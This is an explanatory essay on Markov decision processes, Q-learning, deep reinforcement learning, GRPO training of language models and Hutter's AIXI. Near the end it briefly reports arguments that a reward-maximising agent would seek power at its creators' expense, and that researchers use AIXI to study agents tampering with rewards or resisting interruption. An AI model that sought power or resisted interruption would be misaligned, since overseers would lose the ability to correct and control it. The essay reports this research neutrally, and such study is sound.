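The formula for the linear-quadratic regulator requires linear equations and squared costs, and most decisions have neither. A factory owner, for example, has to decide each day whether to run a worn machine or stop to repair it. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in California, began studying problems of this kind in 1949 and developed dynamic programming to solve them. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) listed possible uses, including production lines, military stores and scheduling patients at a clinic. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) used a machine as its example and described the machine's state by how many items it had produced since each part that might fail was last checked.

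A Markov decision process has five ingredients:

- States are the situations the agent may be in.
- Actions are the options it has in each state.
- Transition probabilities, written *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- Rewards, written *r*(*s*, *a*), are numbers the agent receives as it goes along.
- The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts *γ*ᵗ times as much as one now.

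The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If the only states are "good" and "worn", a machine that wore out yesterday must behave like one that wore out a month ago. If the two behave differently, the modeller has left something out of the state.

### Bellman's equation

The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get from there. Bellman's equation relates it to the values of the states that may follow:

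*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ],

where the sum runs over every possible next state. The reasoning behind it is that, after the first action, an optimal policy must still be optimal from wherever the agent has ended up.

Suppose a good machine earns 10 a day and has an even chance of being worn the next day. A worn machine earns 3 a day and stays worn, unless the owner closes it for a day, earns nothing and has a good machine the day after. With a discount factor of 0.5, which is absurdly impatient for a factory but keeps the arithmetic short, the equations are:

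- *V*(good) = 10 + 0.5 × [0.5*V*(good) + 0.5*V*(worn)]
- *V*(worn) = the larger of 3 + 0.5*V*(worn), for running it, and 0.5*V*(good), for repairing it

To solve the equations by value iteration, the owner guesses that both values are 0, puts these guesses into the right-hand sides to get better values, and repeats with the new values.

| Round | Good machine | Worn machine, if run | Worn machine, if repaired |
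|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.25 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 14.56 | 5.5 | 6.63 |
| 4 | 15.30 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| 10 | 15.99 | 6.99 | 7.99 |

Each round adds a day to the plan. A repair is worthwhile only when at least two days are left. The values approach 16 for a good machine and 8 for a worn one, so the owner should repair a worn machine.

There is only one solution, because each round of the calculation at least halves the largest gap between any two sets of values but leaves a solution unchanged. The same argument works for any discount factor below 1. Value iteration also takes far less work than checking every plan. Choosing between two options on each of thirty days gives over a billion possible plans, while value iteration needs thirty short rounds.

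Engineers have used the theory in almost this form. Kamal Golabi, Ram Kulkarni and George Way modeled Arizona's roads as a Markov decision process, with surface condition as the state and repairs as the actions. They reported in 1982 that the model had saved Arizona $14 million in its first year.

### Learning without the probabilities

The owner of a new machine may have no idea how fast it wears out. In his 1989 thesis, Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning, which finds the best policy without estimating any transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state, meaning the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in *s*′, it makes one change to the table:

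new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [ *r* + *γ* × the largest *Q* in *s*′ ].

The learning rate *α* sets how far the old number moves towards the target in square brackets.

Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and *α* is 0.5. The owner runs the good machine, earns 10 and finds it still good, so the entry for running a good machine rises to 5. The next day the machine earns 10 but wears out, and the entry rises to 7.5. A repair then brings the entry for repairing a worn machine to 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Once the other entries are nearly right, a good machine that stays good gives a target of 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 18, and one that wears out gives 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. Each happens about half the time, so the entry settles around 16, the answer from value iteration. The owner never has to work out the chance of wear, because each target occurs as often as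 the outcome that produces it.

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. They imagined writing each experience on a card and used the deck of cards to define an artificial decision process. The agent's current table is exactly optimal for the deck, which comes to resemble the real world as it grows. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It also requires the table to have a separate entry for every state and action, and Watkins and Dayan warned that the method may not converge correctly otherwise.

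Related ideas have also helped neuroscientists. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as if they signalled the difference between such a target and the old estimate.

### When the table is too big

A factory with twenty machines, each good or worn, has 1,048,576 states. A video game has far more, and the agent will never see most of them. Programmers therefore replace the table with a function, such as a neural network, that estimates values for all states from a shared set of adjustable numbers. Learning about one state then changes the estimates for others and sometimes makes them less accurate.

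Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with a two-state example. All rewards are 0, so both states are worth 0. The program estimates the value of state 1 as *w* and the value of the next state, state 2, as 2*w*. Suppose *w* starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the program updates only state 1. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises *w*, which also raises the target. If each update moves *w* a tenth of the way to the target, a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200.

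The "deadly triad" is the combination of a shared function, targets that depend on the program's own estimates, and data in which states appear in different proportions than under the policy the program is learning about. Any two are usually safe. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, most researchers for some time used only linear functions, which have better convergence guarantees. The theory was right about the risk, but researchers' preference for guarantees probably delayed work on the neural networks that later succeeded.

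### Atari, Go and MuZero

The success of the deep Q-network changed researchers' minds. DeepMind trained it to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games. In more than half of the 49 games, it scored above 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play is 0%. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game.

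The update rule was Watkins's, but the program used all three parts of the deadly triad. DeepMind's engineers added experience replay, in which the program learns from a random sample of past moments, and a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. Kumaran and Hassabis say that performance got much worse without replay. Neither trick restores the 1992 guarantee. In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) analyses target networks mathematically, but for linear functions. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still lists as a practical pitfall the belief that convergence carries over from tables to neural networks.

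Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 versions of deep Q-learning three times on each of 57 games to test how often value estimates became unrealistically large. Given the rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit. Many estimates passed a million and then came back down, and none grew without bound. Target networks made these impossible estimates much rarer. Larger networks made them more common, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Deep Q-learning therefore works far better than the theory gives reason to expect, but its value estimates can be badly wrong during training.

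DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches possible future moves using the exact rules of the game. Its neural network identifies moves worth examining and estimates who will win from each position.

MuZero does the same without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict rewards, values and good moves, and it uses those predictions to search ahead. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of the human level after training on 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less data reached 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

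MuZero's model has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a Markov decision process, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that any planning method for such processes could run on it. But its states are lists of numbers inside a network and needn't correspond to anything in the game. Longer searches kept improving its play in Go, while in Atari the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulated lines of play per move, and the trained network played well with just one. Search still helped during training. When the researchers replaced it with Q-learning on Ms. Pacman, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

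### Training language models

Markov decision processes are now most widely used in language models. *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out the usual formulation. The state is all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. The formulation has no discounting and gives a reward only at the end. This reward may be a score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons or, for a mathematics problem, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

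Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, has no value function at all. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

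Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this is hardly a sequential decision problem any more, because giving every token equal credit effectively makes the whole answer a single action. They found that a much simpler method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own answers after a checker has marked them right or wrong, did about as well on mathematics and arithmetic puzzles. They also blame equal credit for the growing length of answers. The version of GRPO they analyse divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 100-token answer.

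Their criticism applies to the training method more than to the formulation. A solution that is correct for 900 tokens and then contains an error passes through states with very different chances of success, and a good value function would show where the chance dropped. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) tries to recover this information by training a value function that is given other answers to the same question and their rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from value functions through the policy gradient theorem, which shows how to adjust a policy's parameters to increase its expected reward.

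| System | Taken from the theory | Taken from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Q-learning's update rule | Image-processing network, replay, target network |
| MuZero | States, rewards, values and planning | Deep networks, a learned model, vast amounts of play |
| GRPO | Policy gradients and a baseline for comparison | A model already trained on huge amounts of text, automatic checkers, limits on the size of each update |

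It is hard to say how much of the success is due to the theory and how much to neural networks and computing power. Bellman's theory was over fifty years old when the Atari results appeared, which suggests that the networks and computing power had been missing. But the theory supplied the goal for training, which networks and computing power do not define.

### States the agent cannot see

Treating all past text as the state makes the Markov assumption true because nothing is left out, but the agent then hardly ever meets the same state twice. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, demonstrate this with a combination lock that needs ten correct choices in a row and resets after a mistake. A small network given only its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one given its list of past choices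 still failed after 800,000.

They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles, giving it either its past moves or an updated description of the puzzle. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, its success rate was 2.5% with past moves and 76.1% with the description. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the rates were 0.2% and 75.0%. Yuan and Xie conclude that compact states could let models discover new abilities instead of refining old ones. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small model and puzzles whose states are easy to write down. It is less clear what the state of an essay or a legal argument would be.

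In other tasks, the agent's current observation doesn't reveal the full state. A single Atari frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so DeepMind gave the deep Q-network several recent frames at once and gave MuZero the last 32 frames and actions. A partially observable Markov decision process handles the problem more generally. Its states still satisfy the Markov assumption, but the agent receives only partial information about them and keeps a probability for each possible state.

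Suppose the factory owner can't see wear, but knows that a good machine makes 10% of its items defective and a worn one 40%. If the owner thinks there is an even chance that the machine is worn, one defective item raises that probability to 0.5 × 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8. This probability can serve as the state in a new Markov decision process, and Bellman's equation applies again. But the new process has infinitely many states instead of two, one for each probability between 0 and 1, and with twenty machines the owner would need to track over a million probabilities. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem with an unlimited horizon, whether some policy achieves a given level of reward. Partial observability makes the theory much more general but removes the easy calculation that made it attractive.

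Even this model puts the agent outside the world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and has limited computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents such an agent as a small machine inside a world that can run any program. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The paper proves that, if the agent interacts with its surroundings only through its inputs and outputs, its situation is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. So the framework can describe an embedded agent, but the agent is too small to store a solution.

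Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such agents called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. This result depends heavily on the choice of goal, because in their working version an agent whose predictions stop changing scores zero by definition. In their experiments, agents that observed only their own actions sustained interactivity with deep linear networks but not with the nonlinear networks that most AI systems use. The research is at an early stage and has no documented practical use.

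### Generality or economy

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI at the University of Waterloo, considers Markov decision processes much less elegant than AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. He thinks they have probably been far more useful, although he suspects this may be changing as AI becomes more general. He attributes their usefulness to the Markov assumption, which holds exactly for many interesting tasks, such as video games, and makes practical algorithms possible. Some of these algorithms still work when the assumption is slightly wrong. Wyeth expects more from AIXI as a guide to general intelligence, so he has little reason to exaggerate the usefulness of Markov decision processes.

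The record supports him on usefulness, perhaps more strongly than he acknowledges. He regards MuZero as obviously inspired by AIXI, but Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its model as a Markov decision process and cite the standard textbooks on the subject but nothing on AIXI. AIXI may still have had some influence, because David Silver, one of MuZero's creators, had earlier co-written a paper on approximating it.

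His judgment about elegance is easier to dispute. Bellman's equation fits on one line, has exactly one solution, and applies equally to roads, board games and warehouses. In his 1984 autobiography, excerpted by his colleague Dreyfus in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman calls the theory of control under uncertainty "an elegant theory with a good deal of attractive analysis". By then the theory had been successful for decades, which may have influenced his view. When it was new, he called its equations "difficult and fascinating" and warned that most had no neat solution.

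One of Bellman's early examples had a simple solution. A fragile machine can work in either of two gold mines, and each day it either extracts a fixed share of the gold there or breaks for good. The best choice is the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold to the chance of a breakdown. But Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro found that this rule fails in more complicated problems. Bellman's autobiography describes similar disappointments with older methods, after which he decided that there would "never be any elegant, uniform way" to solve such problems with formulas. He turned to computers instead, and wrote that theories "stand or fall, ultimately, upon numbers".

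If elegance means generality, AIXI is more elegant than a Markov decision process, so the less elegant theory has been the more useful one. AIXI needs no list of states, while the user of a Markov decision process has to supply the states and a discount factor, and the answer can depend on both. If the factory owner's discount factor were 0.3 instead of 0.5, for example, it would be better to keep running the worn machine. But if elegance means economy, or how much follows from a few simple ideas, Bellman's equation is as elegant as AIXI, and the comparison is no longer evidence against elegance as a predictor of usefulness. Ease of calculation shouldn't count as part of economy, because elegance would then predict usefulness partly by definition.

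The gap in generality is also smaller than it looks. Treating the whole history as the state turns an environment with a long memory into a Markov decision process, as language model developers do. The theory then lacks a way to learn from histories that never repeat. AIXI's prior is one answer. Language model developers rely instead on networks that generalise from similar text, and Bellman's theory doesn't explain why that works.

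## AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as an agent for every environment that a computer program could simulate. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), as Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

Hutter stressed the theory's elegance from the start. He called it "parameterless" and argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He also acknowledged that its main drawback is that no computer can run it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) says that AIXI's formula fits the main ideas of eight thinkers, including Epicurus, Bayes, Turing and Bellman, into one line. Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-wrote the paper, so this is still partly his own judgment.

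### Solomonoff's prior

The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who published a general method of prediction in 1964. The prior probability of some data is the chance that a universal Turing machine prints them when a coin toss chooses each bit of its program. A particular 3-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and in general a particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ. No program may be the beginning of another, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1.

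Solomonoff's method predicts what comes next by discarding every program that disagrees with the data so far and taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If the data are 0101010101, a program that repeats 01 forever remains. So does one that prints those ten digits and then only zeros, but it needs extra bits to specify when to switch. If it is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight.

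A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, but this hardly matters for pure prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each program. Veness and colleagues give a proof that the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities, over the whole future, is at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693, and the average over a million steps is below 0.0007. Solomonoff's method is almost as insensitive to arbitrary details as the Turing machine.

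### Adding actions

Hutter's agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward. The programs therefore take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI's choice at step *t* is

AIXI chooses its action at time *t* by the rule *a*ₜ = arg max over *a*ₜ of Σ … max over *a*ₜ₊ₘ of Σ [ *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ ] Σ over *q* of 2^−ℓ(*q*), where the unlabeled sums run over possible observations and rewards, *r* is reward, *q* ranges over programs that would produce those observations and rewards given the agent's actions, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits.

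The symbols mean the following:

- *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the action, observation and reward at step *t*, and *m* is how many further steps the agent plans ahead.
- *q* is a program and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that prints exactly *o*₁*r*₁ … *o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ when the universal machine runs it with the actions *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₊ₘ as input. The agent has already seen the first part of that output, so any program that got it wrong drops out.
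- The square brackets contain the total reward in one possible future.
- Each of the other sums covers every observation and reward that might come next, and each "max" means that the agent will pick the best action at that step, given what it has seen by then.
- "arg max" selects the action with the highest result.

Suppose AIXI faces two levers, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. Both predict that the left lever pays 4. The first program has 3 bits and predicts that the right lever pays 2, while the second has 5 bits and predicts that it pays 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. With one pull remaining, the expected rewards are:

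- left: 4
- right: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

With one pull remaining, AIXI pulls the left lever. With two remaining, the right lever has an extra advantage, because AIXI learns from its payment which program is correct. There is an 80% chance that the right lever pays 2 and AIXI then switches to the left lever for 4, and a 20% chance that the right lever pays 10 twice. The expected total is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8, compared with 8 for pulling the left lever twice. So AIXI tries the right lever first, although it has no separate rule for exploring.

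### Optimal by its own standard

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent can expect more reward on average over all these environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Hutter and his former doctoral student Shane Legg turned this average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^−*K* × *V*,

where the sum runs over all computable environments, *K* is the length of the shortest program for an environment, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a million times less.

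AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because they derived the measure from AIXI. Jan Leike, who proved the equivalence in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls it "not surprising".

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a reason for the weighting. Hibbard makes the more practical objection that he wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge of Earth. A system built for driving would drive much better but do worse in almost every other environment.

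The score is also hard to use as a measure, since no one can compute it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test by running agents on a random sample of programs. This shows how well an agent copes with random programs, but not necessarily how well it would do at anything people care about.

### The wrong universal machine

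AIXI does not share Solomonoff induction's insensitivity to the choice of universal machine. Suppose a third program also predicts that the left lever pays 4, but predicts that neither lever will ever pay again once the right lever is pulled. If this program is 13 bits long, its weight is about a thousandth of the first program's, and it has little effect on AIXI's choice. But on a different universal machine it might be only 1 bit long, while the other programs keep their lengths. Its probability would then be 76%, and the expected total from trying the right lever first would fall from 8.8 to about 2.1.

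AIXI would then never pull the right lever, however many pulls it had. It would never discover its mistake, because all three programs agree about the left lever, so pulling it gives no evidence against any of them. Unlike a predictor, which keeps receiving data that correct a bad prior, an agent can avoid those data.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than a chosen minimum. The paper calls the resulting prior dogmatic. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

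Requiring such machines to be able to imitate an ordinary machine with a short translator would not rule them out. If the minimum is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 10-bit translator is enough to imitate one. Also requiring a short translator in the other direction would limit the damage, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

Leike and Hutter's other example, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a fixed lifespan. They construct a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so every action looks equally good throughout the agent's life. They consider this machine unnatural because every program on it must have more bits than the agent's life has steps.

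These results also undermine the measure of intelligence. AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a different machine from the examiner, while an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, because for each agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. They describe their results as "entirely negative", though they say AIXI may still serve as a gold standard.

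It is unclear how much this matters outside the proofs. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice of machine may have practical effects and suggest training on as much varied data as possible. In the example, a record of someone else pulling the right lever and continuing to get paid would refute the third program, but someone would first have to take that risk to produce the record.

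The planning distance *m* is another free choice, and it determined which lever AIXI pulled in the example. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described the theory as "parameter-free", but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as "nearly parameter-free".

### Making it run

Hutter's first remedy for AIXI's incomputability was AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action along with a proof that it isn't overestimating its future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest proven value. The running time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. With *l* = 100, enough for about twelve characters of text, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if every program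 ran for a single step. Hutter argues that AIXI*tl* is more intelligent than any other agent limited to *l* bits and *t* steps per action, but the claim is weakened by the fact that AIXI*tl* itself uses vastly more time than those agents.

The first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer was Monte Carlo AIXI, which Veness and colleagues published in a journal in 2011. It replaces the set of all programs with trees that predict the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits, giving simpler trees more weight. It also samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, and samples the promising ones more often. Even with three actions and three possible results per step, a full search ten steps ahead would have to examine 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, futures.

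The AIXI approximation came close to optimal performance on eight small problems. The table lists how many actions of experience it needed for each problem and how much computing time it then used per action.

| Problem | Actions of experience | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the goal in a corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
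| Choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

It did at least as well as two rival learning programs on every problem they could handle. But half a million moves is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses. The problems also needed little planning. When the researchers replaced the search with a much simpler one, the reward hardly changed on six of the eight problems.

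The program also played a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby walls and any food and ghosts in its direct line of sight, and can smell food a few cells away. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

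Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration, because the calculation that made AIXI try the right lever takes far too long over realistic planning horizons. That calculation is one of the most attractive parts of the theory, and it was among the first they dropped. Within a few years, the deep Q-network was learning Atari games from raw pixels without any prior over programs.

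### Predicting rewards instead of the world

AIXI and the agents previously shown to have similar guarantees all predict what will happen next. Most practical reinforcement learning instead estimates the value of actions directly, as Q-learning does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gave the first proof that an agent that works this way can also be optimal in general environments.

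Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, inserts the totals of its past rewards into its record of experience at regular intervals. It then estimates the total reward that would follow each action by averaging over many possible predictors, giving more weight to those that have predicted better. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one. They prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best possible. For a distance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, taking a random action once in 10,000 steps is enough.

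This guarantee is in one way stronger than any AIXI can offer, because no agent that always acts predictably can get this close to the optimum in every environment. But the optimum here is the best the agent can still do from where it has ended up. If a random action has put it in a pit it can't leave, staying there counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter had made the same criticism of an earlier guarantee.

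AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from others. Suppose a job pays only if a worker completes ten steps correctly, and AIQI watches a clumsy worker who starts well but usually blunders later. AIQI would conclude that starting the job isn't worthwhile, because it learns what starting was worth to that worker. AIXI would learn how the job works and complete all ten steps.

Kim and Lee compared a runnable version of AIQI with Monte Carlo AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and a grid of sixteen cells. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time, but they had restricted Monte Carlo AIXI's search to keep the runs short. They note that Monte Carlo AIXI can reach the best possible performance with far more computing. The three games come from the earlier Monte Carlo AIXI paper, so the approximations have become faster, but on problems no harder than before.

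### Agents inside their world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable. It therefore has no hypothesis in which it is part of the world, or in which the world contains another AIXI. It can represent a falling rock destroying the computer it runs on only as a world in which the rewards happen to stop.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of AIXI without the separation between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. Its actions then become evidence about what similar agents will do.

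Ordinary and embedded agents can choose differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An ordinary agent treats the other's choice as fixed, so it defects, which gives it a higher score either way. An embedded agent that sees a 90% chance of its copy choosing as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for short programs favours this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. Their theorem does not settle whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of the other agent's, which philosophers dispute.

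The theory relies on a reflective oracle to let agents reason about each other without contradiction. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and sometimes answers at random to avoid a paradox. No computer can implement it. The work therefore addresses one half of embedded agency, being part of the world, but not the other, limited computing power. It has no documented practical use.

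Wyeth and Hutter remove a different restriction, that AIXI must maximise a reward that arrives from outside. There are arguments that such an agent would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Wyeth and Hutter instead give the agent a utility function over its whole history, partly in the hope that people could then specify its goals. This change makes it unclear how to interpret programs that stop printing partway through. The probabilities such a program assigns to the next observation might add up to only 0.9, for example, and the missing 0.1 needs an interpretation.

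One interpretation is that the agent dies. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent first. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. This treats death as a reward of 0, so an agent whose rewards are all negative would prefer to die. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change the agent's choices, unlike adding a constant to every utility in ordinary expected utility theory.

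The other interpretation is that the agent has no idea what happens next and prepares for the worst. If rewards are never negative, the worst case is to receive no reward from then on, so both interpretations give AIXI's usual values. With other utility functions, the two interpretations can give different values. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Their mathematics allows other goals, but someone who wants a safe agent still has to write down the right utility function.

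### What DeepMind took from it

Any benefit AIXI has had for building systems was indirect. MuZero shares an author with Monte Carlo AIXI, but it has nothing like a prior over programs, and its paper cites no work on AIXI. Both systems use a search method descended from one that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, which explains much of the resemblance between them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues do cite two papers that Joel Veness co-wrote after his work on AIXI, one on the Atari games as a benchmark and one on the deep Q-network. So people moved from the theory to practical systems and may have carried some of its ideas along. Shared authors are weak evidence of that, though, since researchers often change their methods when they change projects.

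There is better evidence that the theory affected DeepMind's goals. Legg co-founded the company in 2010. A year later, Legg and Veness wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would "lack reliable techniques for measuring progress" towards general machines. DeepMind's 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, which both co-wrote, cites Legg and Hutter's definition in describing a single program with many abilities as a central goal of the field. It is harder to say whether DeepMind would have acted differently without AIXI. Other researchers had been running competitions for general game-playing programs since 2005.

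*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, concedes that modern AI is "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory" and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. This is the most telling evidence here because Hutter and Legg have every reason to claim more. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build an engine. The comparison leaves open that the theory could become useful later. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, long after Watt's engines were at work, and Rudolf Diesel used it in the 1890s to design a more efficient one.

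AIXI has clearly influenced research in AI safety. Kim and Lee call the theory central to agent foundations, and researchers have used it to study how powerful agents might tamper with their rewards or resist interruption. A precise model of an extremely capable agent is convenient for such studies, even though nobody can build the agent. Whether the conclusions apply to real systems depends on how closely those systems resemble AIXI.

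### Language models as compressors

Training a language model to predict the next word or part of a word is equivalent to training it to compress text. With a suitable code, a word that the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits to store and a word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, so better predictions produce shorter files. Solomonoff's method is the ideal limit of such a predictor, and Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing training on internet text as an approximation to it with limited resources. Tools that let a model plan and search would then play the role of the rest of AIXI's formula.

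A 2023 experiment by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, gives this view some support. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mostly on text, to compress pieces of photographs. It reduced them to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, a standard image format. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the pictures. Still, they show that the model had learned to detect patterns of a kind that was rare in its training data.

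But the link between prediction and compression is older than both AIXI and Solomonoff's method. Claude Shannon set it out in 1948, and by 1951 he was asking people to guess the next letter in English text to estimate how far the language can be compressed. Decades later, developers of neural language models used the same measure of error without needing a prior over programs to justify it.

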